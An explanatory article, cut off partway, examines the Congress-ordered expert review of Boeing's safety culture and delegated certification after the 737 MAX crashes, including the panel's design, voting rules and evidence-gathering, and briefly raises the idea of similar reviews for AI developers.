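# The Expert Review of Boeing's Safety Culture Ordered by Congress, and Whether a Law Could Order One for AI Developers

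## Delegated certification, safety culture and the 737 MAX crashes

In March 2023 a panel of 24 experts began to examine how Boeing manages safety and whether it was fit to certify its own airliners on the government's behalf. The US Congress had ordered the review in section 103 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which it passed in December 2020 after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The panel reported in February 2024 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. Its final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

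A law could in principle require a similar panel to review a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. How far the Boeing case applies to AI developers depends partly on a long-standing arrangement in aviation, in which the regulator appoints a company's employees to do part of the regulator's job.

### Three certificates and a small regulator

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Elias, 2021), describes the three approvals an airliner needs before it can carry passengers. A type certificate covers the design, and the FAA reviews engineering data, inspections and tests to establish that the design meets minimum safety standards. A production certificate covers the factory and depends on whether the manufacturer can reproduce the design reliably. An airworthiness certificate states that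 an individual aircraft conforms to the approved design and is safe to fly, and every aircraft needs its own on leaving final assembly.

A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, and a manufacturer can apply to amend it. The 737 received its first type certificate in 1967. Boeing brought the MAX to market in 2017 under the latest of many amendments, and the FAA never required a completely new type certification for any 737 variant.

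Federal agencies have used private individuals for some certification work since the 1920s. They delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any inspector and because government staff are limited. The FAA's certification service had about 1,350 people in 2021 to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. The FAA says that delegating routine tasks frees its staff for safety-critical and novel ones. Congress mostly agreed, and in 2018 was still pressing the agency to make full use of delegation. Regulators in other countries delegate too. In the United States, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data cited in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

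The FAA now delegates tasks to companies through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it created by regulation in 2005 and put fully into effect in 2009. A company that receives the authorization is called an ODA holder, and the employees who perform the delegated tasks make up its ODA unit. They are called unit members, or authorized representatives in documents from the years when the MAX was developed. Boeing has held an ODA since 2009, and by 2021 its delegated authority covered all three kinds of certificate.

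### One design change, from engineer to regulator

Suppose Boeing redesigns a fuel valve for a new model. The company first writes a certification plan, which lists the rules that apply to the valve and the test or analysis it will use for each. The FAA decides which items to keep for its own engineers and which to leave to the unit. A Boeing engineer then runs the tests and writes a report arguing that the valve meets the rules, which in certification is called showing compliance.

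Finding compliance is the regulator's job, but for a delegated item the report goes to a unit member, another Boeing employee, who judges it as the FAA would and accepts it or sends it back. According to the panel's summary of the rules, the unit member is "legally distinct from" Boeing while doing this and must act independently of it. Under the regulations, published in the eCFR, a unit member may not issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself.

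An FAA team supervises the unit as a whole. According to Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's overview, the team approves the holder's procedures, reviews its work and can narrow its authority. An office in Seattle supervised Boeing's unit. The House staff report lists 45 people in that office in 2019, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. They oversaw about 1,500 unit members, or more than 60 for each engineer.

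Commercial pressure can affect almost any point in this chain. The engineer works to a schedule, and leaders of the MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The unit member is paid by Boeing, answers to Boeing supervisors and may have design work to do besides the delegated work. The regulations require the holder to ensure that neither conflicting duties nor "other interference" affects a unit member's performance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), which explains the committee's reform bill, gives harassing, berating and threatening as examples of interference. Unit members may also feel pressure without being threatened, because Boeing sets their pay.

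Engineers who certified designs for the FAA also had less direct contact with the agency. Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its designees, and each dealt regularly with a contact there. Under the ODA system, Boeing appointed the unit members, and its managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to limit the number of questions reaching the agency. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees under the earlier system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

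Boeing could also bypass the unit and press FAA managers directly. The House staff found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. One FAA employee complained in an anonymous survey that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want."

### Safety culture and safety management

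Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organization treats risk, including whether people report problems and whether anyone listens. The panel took its model from James Reason, a scholar of organizational accidents, who argued in a 1997 book that managers can build such a culture piece by piece. He named five components, which Boeing had adopted in its own policy.

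An invented case shows how the five components of a safety culture differ. A mechanic on a fuselage line drills a hole too close to the edge of a panel, and nobody sees. In a reporting culture, she logs the mistake anyway. She does so because the plant also has a just culture, in which her supervisor treats an honest mistake as information, a colleague who forged an inspection stamp would be disciplined, and everyone knows the difference. In a flexible culture, authority moves to whoever understands the problem, so the mechanic or an inspector can hold the aircraft at its station even though a production manager outranks them both. If the plant then discovers a worn drilling guide and replaces it on every line, it has a learning culture. The company has an informed culture if the executives who are about to raise the production rate know how many such holes turned up last month and what that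 number implies. Reason thought an informed culture was close to being safety culture itself, since the other components contribute to it.

A safety management system (SMS) is the formal counterpart, a company's written procedures for handling risk. The standard international framework has four parts. Safety policy sets objectives and makes specific executives accountable for them. Safety risk management involves finding hazards, judging their likelihood and severity, and reducing them. Safety assurance checks whether the reductions worked. Safety promotion covers training and communication. For the misdrilled hole, safety risk management would produce the new drilling guide, and safety assurance would count defects afterwards.

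A company can have all four on paper and still lack the culture, because the procedures depend on what people report. If a mechanic expects to lose a shift for reporting problems, she logs nothing. The hazard list then looks clean, the defect count falls, and an auditor who compares the paperwork with the standard finds everything in order. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warns in its safety manual that an organization that meets every safety management requirement but lacks a positive safety culture is likely to underperform.

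The way Boeing came to adopt an SMS gives some reason for caution about what the procedures prove. In 2009 the company told the FAA that it embraced the concept but expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance, and that it preferred voluntary adoption to a rule. In 2015 it promised to adopt an SMS in a settlement of FAA enforcement cases. The FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business in 2020, after both crashes.

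A company can also fail to learn from a report that reaches the right person. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant in Renton, Washington, that built the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 program that production pressure was damaging quality and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing airplane. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told the manager the military would halt production over such problems, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising output. The account of the meeting is Pierson's, and the official inquiries traced the crashes chiefly to the aircraft's design and certification.

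### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa and killed all 157.

Both aircraft carried new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots pulled it up. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The pilots' manuals for the MAX did not mention MCAS.

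In late November 2018, between the two accidents, the FAA estimated that the existing design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet, according to Elias. The agency judged that new instructions to pilots would contain the danger until July 2019 while Boeing rewrote the software, and it let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and lifted the order in November 2020.

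### What the inquiries said about delegation and pressure

The inquiries agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents and later delegated it to Boeing. The FAA also delegated more of the MAX's certification over time, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The ODA system was meant for delegating familiar, low-risk work, and MCAS was neither. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA did not see the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019.

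Part of the explanation lies in what unit members did not pass on. The House staff documented four cases:

- In 2013 a unit member agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The meeting's minutes warned that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact."
- In 2016 a unit member questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the point, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.
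- Several unit members knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes four seconds.
- In 2017 a unit member knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet, and that Boeing was still delivering aircraft in that condition.

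The investigators found no sign that any of this reached the FAA through the unit members. Boeing disputed the first case, writing to the committee that the 2013 meeting had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The staff replied that the same record limited the name to internal use. They also conceded that often no rule required a unit member to tell the FAA, which limits how much stricter enforcement could fix.

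The evidence of direct pressure comes mainly from a survey Boeing ran among its unit members in November 2016, after the FAA had found signs of trouble. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX program knew of the survey but told investigators that undue pressure was not a significant issue. Seven audits by Boeing's own unit in 2018 and 2019 found no breach of the rules on pressure, although one recorded doubts that the reporting process would protect those who used it. The FAA, however, opened a formal compliance action in November 2018 over five specific allegations of interference, conflicting duties and pressure from outside the unit.

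Opinion divided over what this implied for delegation. The House staff blamed excessive delegation and conflicts of interest inherent in the system. A special committee of experts appointed by the secretary of transportation concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and effective and should continue, with revisions to make the units fully independent when they act for the FAA. It added that treating the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both depend on whether employees can be independent of their employer.

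In February 2021, two months after Congress passed its law, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX, but that Boeing's ODA structure still did not ensure that its unit members were adequately independent. The auditors were also unsure whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk. Whistleblowers later gave the Senate Commerce Committee a similar account of understaffed FAA offices and a continuing risk of undue pressure.

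## How Congress designed the review

Section 103 began as part of a House bill whose sponsors interpreted the evidence on the 737 MAX differently. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Democratic members drew on their staff's investigation and Republican members on the outside expert reviews. In the floor debate (Congressional Record, 2020), the committee's Democratic chair, Peter DeFazio, called the system broken. Its senior Republican, Sam Graves, replied that the experts saw no need to dismantle it. An outside review of Boeing was compatible with both views because it could lead to removing Boeing's delegated powers or to fixing them.

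The sponsors introduced the bill on 29 September 2020, the committee approved it the next day, and the House passed an amended version on 17 November. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own bill that month. The final Act built on both bills, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's press release *House T&I and Senate Commerce Committee Leaders Applaud Passage of Comprehensive Aircraft* (2020). Congress attached the Act to a year-end spending law, where the Act's section 103 starts on page 1,130.

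Congress had ordered an expert panel on delegation once before, in 2018. Under the law, which the website CustomsMobile reprints, that panel was to have up to 20 members, each with at least five years' experience of the ODA program, and was to survey ODA holders on matters such as the timeliness and efficiency of certification. Congress assigned the 2020 panel to review a single company and gave it the power to enter the company's premises and inspect its records, which the 2018 panel had no power to do.

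### The questions and the yardstick

In the text that the U.S. Congress enacted, the panel had three questions to answer about the ODA holder:

- How far do its safety management processes "promote or foster" a safety culture consistent with the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual*?
- How effective are its measures to instill "a commitment to safety above all other priorities" in the employees and contractors who support delegated work?
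- Given its organizational structure, the requirements on its officers and employees, and its safety culture, is it capable of making reasonable and appropriate decisions about the tasks the FAA has delegated to it?

A fourth clause allowed the FAA's administrator, but not the panel, to add other matters in the public interest.

In the House version, the first question was how far the company "has implemented a safety culture", which concerns how people behave. In the final version, it is whether the company's processes promote such a culture, which a panel can partly answer from documents. The third question is whether Boeing should do the FAA's work, and safety culture itself is one of the grounds for judging that. This question matters most for delegation because it lets a panel treat a poor safety culture as a reason to doubt a company's certification decisions, even if nobody has found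 a defective part.

None of the three questions concerns the FAA. DeFazio had told the House about a recent survey in which 56 percent of FAA safety employees who worked on certification thought outside influence was affecting the agency's safety decisions. He called this evidence of a broken safety culture at the FAA. The panel could still read FAA records and interview FAA staff, and it addressed some of its recommendations to the agency.

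Congress did not have to define safety culture itself because it named the manual's fourth edition, or any similar successor. It also had no domestic rule to name, since the FAA did not yet require aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system. The same Act ordered the FAA to start requiring one. Another advantage of the manual was that neither Boeing nor the FAA had written it for the review.

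But it sets out principles and has no pass mark, so the panel had to devise much of the test itself. The ODA Expert Panel's final report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, describes how the members read each phrase. They took "safety management processes" to mean those in Boeing's SMS, and went back to 2009, when Boeing received its ODA. They took their definition of "effectiveness" from a dictionary. "Measures instituted" could mean either the actions Boeing had taken or the metrics it used to judge them, so the panel looked for both. It then compared results with the objectives in Boeing's own policies. Part of the standard for the second question therefore came from Boeing, although the members also drew on industry material and their own experience.

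### Why the law reached only Boeing

Section 103 covers "each holder" of an ODA for the design and production of transport airplanes. It does not name Boeing, but the Act's definition of transport airplanes, in section 137, narrows the coverage to that company.

The FAA's usual transport category includes large business jets. According to Elias, its threshold is a maximum takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds or a configuration of 20 or more seats. The Act's definition is narrower because the aircraft must also be designed for operation by an airline and certified to carry at least 30 passengers, or be a cargo version of such an aircraft or a "combi" that carries both passengers and freight. Boeing was the only company that met the Act's criteria. Gulfstream holds an ODA but builds business jets rather than airliners, and Airbus builds airliners whose designs are certified by European regulators.

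The drafters knew this. In its explanation of the bill, the House committee said that the panel would review "The Boeing Company's ODA, safety culture, and capability". The office of Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the enacted section in the same way. Another clause of the House bill also referred to a company without naming it. It urged the FAA to enforce a settlement signed on 18 December 2015 with "the holder of a type certificate and production certificate for transport airplanes", and only one company had signed such a settlement.

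The panel concluded that the definition also confined its review to Boeing Commercial Airplanes, one of the company's three business units. This excluded the defense and services units, although people in a company-wide engineering function handled some of the airliner business's safety and delegated work.

### Who sat on the panel

Congress fixed the number of seats and the kind of person who could fill each one.

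| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| FAA employees from aircraft certification and flight standards | 5 |
| Unions representing FAA engineers and FAA safety inspectors | 2 |
| Unions representing airline pilots | 2 |
| Unions representing workers who design and assemble transport airplanes | 2 |
| Airline employees who help to run a safety management system | 4 |
| Representatives of ODA holders | 4 |
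| NASA | 2 |
| Independent engineering experts | 2 |
| A lawyer who knows the duties of ODA holders | 1 |
| Total | 24 |

The House version of the bill gave the review panel 22 seats. The final text added a lawyer and a representative of the union for engineers who design airliners. The union for the machinists who build them already had a seat. In practice, both unions represented Boeing workers.

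The law reserved no seat for Boeing's management but did not exclude it outright. The clause on ODA holders only gave preference to makers of other products, such as engines and smaller aircraft. The FAA followed that preference, and its *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Membership Roster* (2023) lists Bell, GE Aviation, Gulfstream and Pratt & Whitney.

Congress also tried to make the panel somewhat independent of the FAA office that supervised Boeing. Of the three seats for certification staff, two were for people who had overseen companies that do not make transport airplanes. The third was for someone who had overseen companies that do, and the roster includes the manager of the FAA's Boeing office. The manager knew the company well but was also helping to judge a system that the office was responsible for.

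Other safeguards were uneven. The lawyer could not have worked for Boeing in the previous ten years. The two independent experts needed a relevant degree and 20 years' experience, and could not have been political appointees at the FAA, but the law did not bar them from having worked for Boeing. Every member had to tell the FAA about any financial interests that they, a spouse or a dependent had in companies that make transport airplanes, their engines or their major parts. Financial interests included paid employment, so an engine maker's representative would have had to disclose the job that qualified that person for the panel. The law did not require anyone to sell shares or stand aside. The House bill would have made the FAA publish the disclosures without names, but the final Act dropped that requirement.

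At most five of the 24 members (those from NASA, the two experts and the lawyer) came from outside the airlines, the manufacturers, the unions and the FAA, and NASA buys spacecraft from Boeing. The panel was therefore fairly independent of Boeing's management but much less independent of the aviation industry and its regulator. One argument for this choice is that few people outside the industry and the FAA have run or supervised an ODA. The drawback is that a member from an engine maker with its own ODA has reason to resist a recommendation that would tighten the rules for every ODA holder.

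The FAA added to its influence when it set up the panel, using terms that section 103 neither required nor prevented. Its call for members, *Organization Designation Authorizations for Transport Airplanes Expert Review Panel Membership* (2022), says that they serve at the administrator's pleasure and that their employers bear the costs. Section 103 provided no money for the panel. The agency's *Charter of the Organization Designation Authorizations for Transport Airplanes Expert Review Panel* (2022) gave an FAA executive overall responsibility for the panel's activities and performance. That executive would choose an FAA co-chair, who would choose the other co-chair from the members.

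### What 10, 13 and 18 members could do

The panel could include a finding in its report if 10 members endorsed it, and a recommendation if 18 did. It needed the approval of 13 members, a majority of its total membership, to enter Boeing's premises, read records or interview employees.

A finding needed the endorsement of ten of the 24 members (about 42 percent), and a recommendation needed 18 (75 percent). Because these were fixed numbers rather than shares of the votes cast, a member who abstained or stayed away had the same effect as one who voted no. A finding could go into the report over the opposition of 14 members, and in principle the report could contain two contradictory findings, each with ten supporters. Any seven members could block a recommendation by withholding their support.

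The House had set the same thresholds of 10 and 18 for its panel of 22, so adopting a recommendation required 82 percent of the members, and five could block it. Congress added two seats without changing the thresholds, which made recommendations somewhat easier to adopt.

Several combinations of members could have blocked a recommendation:

- The four airline members and the four from ODA holders made eight, one more than they needed.
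- The five FAA employees and the two representatives of FAA unions made exactly seven.
- The six union members fell one short.

The second combination was less likely because FAA managers and their technical experts had disagreed over Boeing before, and the union seats gave those experts a representative whom management had not chosen. Airlines and ODA holders had more in common, although airlines are also customers and suffer when an aircraft is badly made.

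The rules made it fairly easy for members to report a problem but hard to recommend a solution. Suppose instead that the FAA employees, the airlines and the ODA holders, 13 members in all, had opposed the other 11. The 11 could have put a critical finding in the report, since that took only ten members, but they could not have ordered an inspection to support it or made any recommendations. The 13 could have refused access, but they could not have passed a recommendation either.

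The 18-vote threshold meant that any recommendation that passed had support from at least two of the eight industry members and at least one of the seven who came from the FAA or its unions. This made the recommendations hard for Boeing or the agency to dismiss as the work of outsiders. The threshold also created a risk that members would weaken a proposal to reach 18 votes, or drop it. The law did not require the panel to publish its vote counts or the proposals that failed, so a reader of the report cannot tell how often this happened.

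Dissenting members had a partial remedy, because the panel had to append any member's or group's dissenting views to its report and the FAA had to publish them with it. Seventeen members who lost a vote on a recommendation could have explained their position this way, but the FAA would not have had to answer them. The published report contains no dissent. Its three appendices cover the membership, definitions and reference documents.

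### Access and confidentiality

With 13 votes in favor, the panel could enter Boeing's premises to inspect records or for "other purposes", interview employees of Boeing or the FAA, and read unredacted records held by either. The House bill had limited the last power to records held by FAA staff. The final Act extended it to Boeing's files, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but only to records "directly necessary" for the panel's work. Access to Boeing's files was probably the most important change Congress made to the panel's powers, because the House investigation had found that much of what Boeing knew about MCAS had never reached the FAA.

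The panel could not issue subpoenas or take testimony under oath, and section 103 set no penalty for refusing to cooperate. The interview power covered only employees, although the second question also concerned contractors, so talking to the panel was voluntary for former employees and suppliers.

Boeing nevertheless had strong reasons to cooperate. The U.S. Code requires an ODA holder to "cooperate fully" with the FAA's oversight of the delegation, and the FAA could take the delegation away. It is less clear whether this duty extends to an outside panel, because the statute refers to the administrator's oversight.

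In return for access, Congress required members from outside the federal government to sign agreements never to disclose the non-public information they saw, except as the law required. Federal employees did not sign, because a criminal statute already binds them to protect trade secrets. Boeing could mark a record as proprietary, but if the panel disagreed, an FAA employee who was not a political appointee would decide what to withhold from the public. The House version had given that decision to the FAA's deputy chief counsel. Under either version, the FAA would have decided what the public could learn from a review that touched on its own supervision of Boeing.

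Federal law bars the FAA from releasing certain safety information that companies submit voluntarily, including data produced for a safety management system. Companies might share less if they expected publication. Section 103 therefore treated such information as voluntarily submitted when a company shared it with the panel. This kept the information protected even though the panel could demand it.

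Congress also exempted the panel from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, as it had the 2018 panel. That law generally requires the government's outside advisory panels to meet in public, keep minutes and have a fairly balanced membership. The exemption let the panel keep Boeing employees' accounts and company documents out of open meetings. It also meant the public could not watch the panel deliberate, and the FAA's charter closed the meetings to anyone without the co-chairs' approval.

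Publication was the main counterweight. The panel had to send its report to the FAA and the responsible committees of Congress at the same time, and the FAA had to post it on its website within five days, so the agency could not shelve the report or edit it first. The panel ceased to exist once it submitted the report, so its members had no formal role in checking what happened next.

### What the FAA had to do with the report

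Under Section 103, the panel made its recommendations to the FAA's administrator, who then had two duties with deadlines. The section did not require Boeing to carry out any recommendation, or even to reply to one.

Within six months of receiving the recommendations, the administrator had to publish a detailed explanation for each one the FAA rejected and send it to Congress. The explanation had to state whether the administrator thought the recommendation would fail to improve safety. This made it harder for the FAA to reject a recommendation quietly, but the law required little of the agency when it agreed with one. The FAA never had to publish an explanation, because it announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations. The requirement also didn't cover findings, so the FAA would not have had to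 respond to a finding with no recommendation attached, even if 17 members had endorsed it.

Within a year, the administrator had to report to the congressional committees on four matters:

- whether the FAA had concluded that Boeing could perform all its delegated functions safely and reliably and, if not, what corrective actions it had required and by when, or the status of any investigation
- how far each accepted recommendation had been carried out
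- the status of procedures for focused oversight of Boeing's delegated work on new and derivative airliners
- the FAA's efforts to hire more engineers, inspectors and other experts to supervise the company

The first item was the most demanding because the FAA had to say whether Boeing was fit to keep its powers, not just describe faults and suggest repairs, as the panel could. Unlike the explanations for rejected recommendations, this report went only to Congress, and section 103 did not require anyone to publish it.

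The law also stated that, after reviewing the panel's findings, the administrator "may limit, suspend, or terminate" the ODA and may require corrective action before restoring it. This provision covered findings as well as recommendations, so a criticism that only ten panel members supported could have contributed to a sanction. The FAA could already narrow or withdraw an ODA, and a separate clause preserved that power. The new wording mainly made clear that Congress considered the loss of delegated powers a possible outcome of the review.

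The FAA would have found this threat difficult to carry out. If it had ended the ODA, its small Boeing office would have had to take over the unit members' work or let certification slow down. The next section of the Act authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain technical staff. DeFazio said the same sum in the House bill would pay for about 100 people. The FAA could more realistically take back particular tasks, which the word "limit" allowed.

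### A single review

Congress told the FAA to convene the panel within 30 days of the Act, or by late January 2021. The agency missed that deadline by more than two years. The panel had 270 days to report. The House bill would have counted them from the day the FAA established the panel, but the final Act counted them from the panel's first meeting, so a late start by the FAA did not shorten the panel's time. Neither version set a penalty for delay.

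The section does not specify any event or finding that would start another review. The panel would not reconvene after another crash, a rise in manufacturing defects, or a run of complaints from unit members about interference.

The House wanted recurring reviews in addition to the panel. Section 6 of its bill ordered the FAA to review each design ODA holder at least once every seven years and to judge the holder's capability partly on its safety culture. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said this included checking whether the whole organization followed its SMS and its voluntary reporting system. By the time the House passed the bill, the text named the procedures manual instead of the SMS, but safety culture was still a basis for the review. The final Act kept the seven-year interval but requires the FAA to audit "each ODA unit and its procedures", and the provision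 does not mention culture.

That audit is also the FAA's own work, with no outside members, no voting rules and no duty to publish the result. Congress would have to pass a new law to get another review like the one in section 103. The FAA could assemble outside advisers on its own, but they would not have the power that section 103 gave the review panel to read Boeing's unredacted records.

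## How the panel was formed and gathered its evidence

The FAA had 30 days, until 26 January 2021, to convene the panel, but the panel first met on 1 March 2023, 25 months late. The U.S. Congress gave the panel 270 days from that meeting to report, until 26 November 2023. The panel reported on 26 February 2024, three months after that deadline. On the original timetable, Congress would have had the report by late October 2021.

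### Why the panel started late

At a Senate hearing on 3 November 2021, FAA administrator Steve Dickson testified that the agency was "standing up" the panel. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, objected that Congress had wanted timely advice on whether to rein in Boeing's delegated authority, and she entered into the record a letter from victims' families who wanted the FAA to withdraw that authority. The published record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Aviation Safety Reform* (2024), suggests some confusion about the FAA's progress. Cantwell said she understood that a panel was already meeting. Dickson's written testimony described a panel that met regularly, but its job was to review designers' assumptions about matters such as how quickly pilots respond. The FAA did not call for members for the Boeing panel until 2022.

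Dickson gave no reason for this delay in his opening remarks or written testimony. He noted that the Act contained more than 100 requirements and described the work on them as "still in the early stages." The FAA was also behind on an aviation law from 2018. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Panel Grills FAA Chief Over Implementation of Congressional Directives*, that law called for at least 18 new regulations and 119 studies and reports, and many of its deadlines were unrealistic. A backlog is the most likely explanation for the late start, although this is an inference.

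Thirty days was probably not enough. The FAA had to find candidates, obtain nominees from six unions, and collect financial disclosures and confidentiality agreements. After naming the members, it took another 55 days to hold the first meeting. The Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA SMS Compliance Review Act of 2026* (2026), which Cantwell drafted to order a similar review of the FAA's own safety management system, gives the agency 60 days. None of this explains a two-year delay, but the law ordering the Boeing review set no penalty, so senators could do little except complain at hearings.

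The delay also changed what the panel could study. In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and moved the administration of its ODA away from the design engineers. In 2022 it gave ODA unit members an ombudsperson to advise them on concerns about their work. A panel that met in early 2021 would have seen the company before these changes and could have influenced them, but by 2023 the panel was judging an unfinished reorganization.

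### The members and their ties

The FAA named 24 members to the panel on 5 January 2023 (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. FAA names experts to review Boeing safety culture after fatal crashes*, Reuters). One of them was James Tidball, a certification manager at the American arm of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. Airbus withdrew him about a week later because the review would focus on a single manufacturer, according to AirInsight's *FAA review panel to judge Boeing's safety policy*. His departure removed an obvious objection to the panel, that one of its members would be reading a rival's internal documents.

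Two union seats also changed hands. John Cinnamon replaced Brian Lesko for the Air Line Pilots Association before the first meeting. The FAA's rosters show that William Moore replaced Richard Perry for the safety inspectors' union at some point between February and August 2023. The final members were:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| FAA | Michael Bartron (co-chair), John Caldwell, Kavin Krum, Linda Navarro, Jim Phoenix |
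| Unions of FAA engineers and inspectors | Jeffrey Palmer, William Moore |
| Pilots' unions | John Cinnamon, Harvey Meek |
| Unions representing Boeing workers | Jon Holden (machinists), Richard Plunkett (engineers) |
| Airlines | Lawrence Brinsfield (FedEx), Shannon Ferrington (Southwest), Cheryl Hurst (American), Raju Tumarada (United) |
| Other ODA holders | Valerie Egan (Bell), Patrick Ewald (GE), Brian Farmer (Gulfstream), Keith Morgan (Pratt & Whitney, co-chair) |
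| NASA | Immanuel Barshi, Tracy Dillinger |
| Independent engineering experts | Javier de Luis (MIT), Najmedin Meshkati (University of Southern California) |
| Lawyer | Sarah MacLeod (Obadal, Filler, MacLeod & Klein) |

De Luis had the closest tie to the crashes. His sister Graziella died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and he joined the panel at Cantwell's urging, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. He had already publicly called the approval of MCAS "a monumental failure" by Boeing and the FAA, in remarks that appear in Town and Country Today's *Brother of plane crash victim to aid review of Boeing safety*. His 40-year career in industry as an aerospace engineer met the law's requirements for the seat.

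Other members had reasons to want Boeing to do well. Southwest, American and United flew the MAX and had ordered many more. GE and Pratt & Whitney make engines for Boeing aircraft. Holden and Plunkett represented unions whose members depend on Boeing for their jobs, although a union also has an interest in showing that management ignores its workers.

Jim Phoenix managed the FAA office that supervised Boeing, and the panel interviewed FAA staff who did the supervising. The panel did not disclose whether Phoenix took part in interviews with people who worked for him. Linda Navarro worked in the FAA's central ODA office, which also supplied the analysts who helped the panel process its evidence.

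The panel had strong practical knowledge of delegation because six members, including two of the panel's four airline members, were running or had run an ODA for their own companies. It also had two specialists in safety culture, Dillinger and Meshkati. Dillinger ran NASA's safety culture program and had served on the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Meshkati had studied accidents at nuclear plants and oil installations, and he described James Reason, whose five-part model the panel used, as his mentor.

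### Requests and confidentiality

The full panel met at least two hours a week for almost a year. In April 2023 it visited a Boeing site near Seattle, where the chief aerospace safety office and the administrators of the ODA presented their work. Boeing named two employees as contacts, and every later request went through them.

The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* discloses that, besides the confidentiality agreement with the FAA, members signed one with Boeing that the law had not required. The panel wrote that the agreements prevented it from using assistants, so 24 people with other jobs had to read the material themselves. This may help explain why the report was late, though the panel gave no reason.

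Boeing supplied more than 4,000 pages and stamped them as proprietary. The agreements barred the panel from putting any proprietary information in its report. The report does not mention any challenge to those stamps. Its 33 references are all published material, such as regulations, Boeing's public policies and Reason's book. Readers therefore cannot check the panel's reading of Boeing's internal procedures against the procedures themselves.

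### Documents, surveys and interviews

The panel divided the work among three teams, which met separately and together to draft the findings.

The documentation team read more than 100 procedures and policies, assessed them against the three questions in the law, and picked out 41 that defined Boeing's procedures, technical guidance and organization. Boeing revised some of its safety management documents while the panel was working, and "Major Rewrite" was the only explanation attached to a new edition of the main manual.

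This kind of evidence can show that a rule is missing, unclear or out of date, but not whether people follow the rules. The panel described its material mainly as policies, procedures and presentations, which a company writes to explain itself. The House investigators, by contrast, had found the 2013 plan for describing MCAS to outsiders in meeting minutes.

The survey team used seven surveys that Boeing and the two unions of its workers had conducted. It sorted responses as positive or negative for each of the law's questions. If a mechanic had written that he reported a defect and never heard back, for example, the team would presumably have counted the comment as negative on safety culture. The team also looked at the numerical results but put more weight on the sentiments and nuances in the answers.

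The surveys gave the panel thousands of responses, far more than it could have collected in interviews. But the questions had been written for other purposes, and the panel did not publish them, the survey dates, the response rates or the number of answers it sorted each way. It also didn't report the results of Boeing's surveys separately from those of the unions. Boeing had a reason to present its efforts favorably and the unions had a reason to record complaints, so agreement between the two would have been strong evidence. Where the panel named the surveys behind a finding, it cited only those of the unions.

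Interviews were the panel's main source of new evidence. Its members held more than 250 over 11 weeks, each lasting at least an hour. They spoke to people at six Boeing locations or online, from line workers to senior executives and one board member. They also interviewed FAA executives, managers and members of the teams that supervised Boeing, using questions written for FAA staff.

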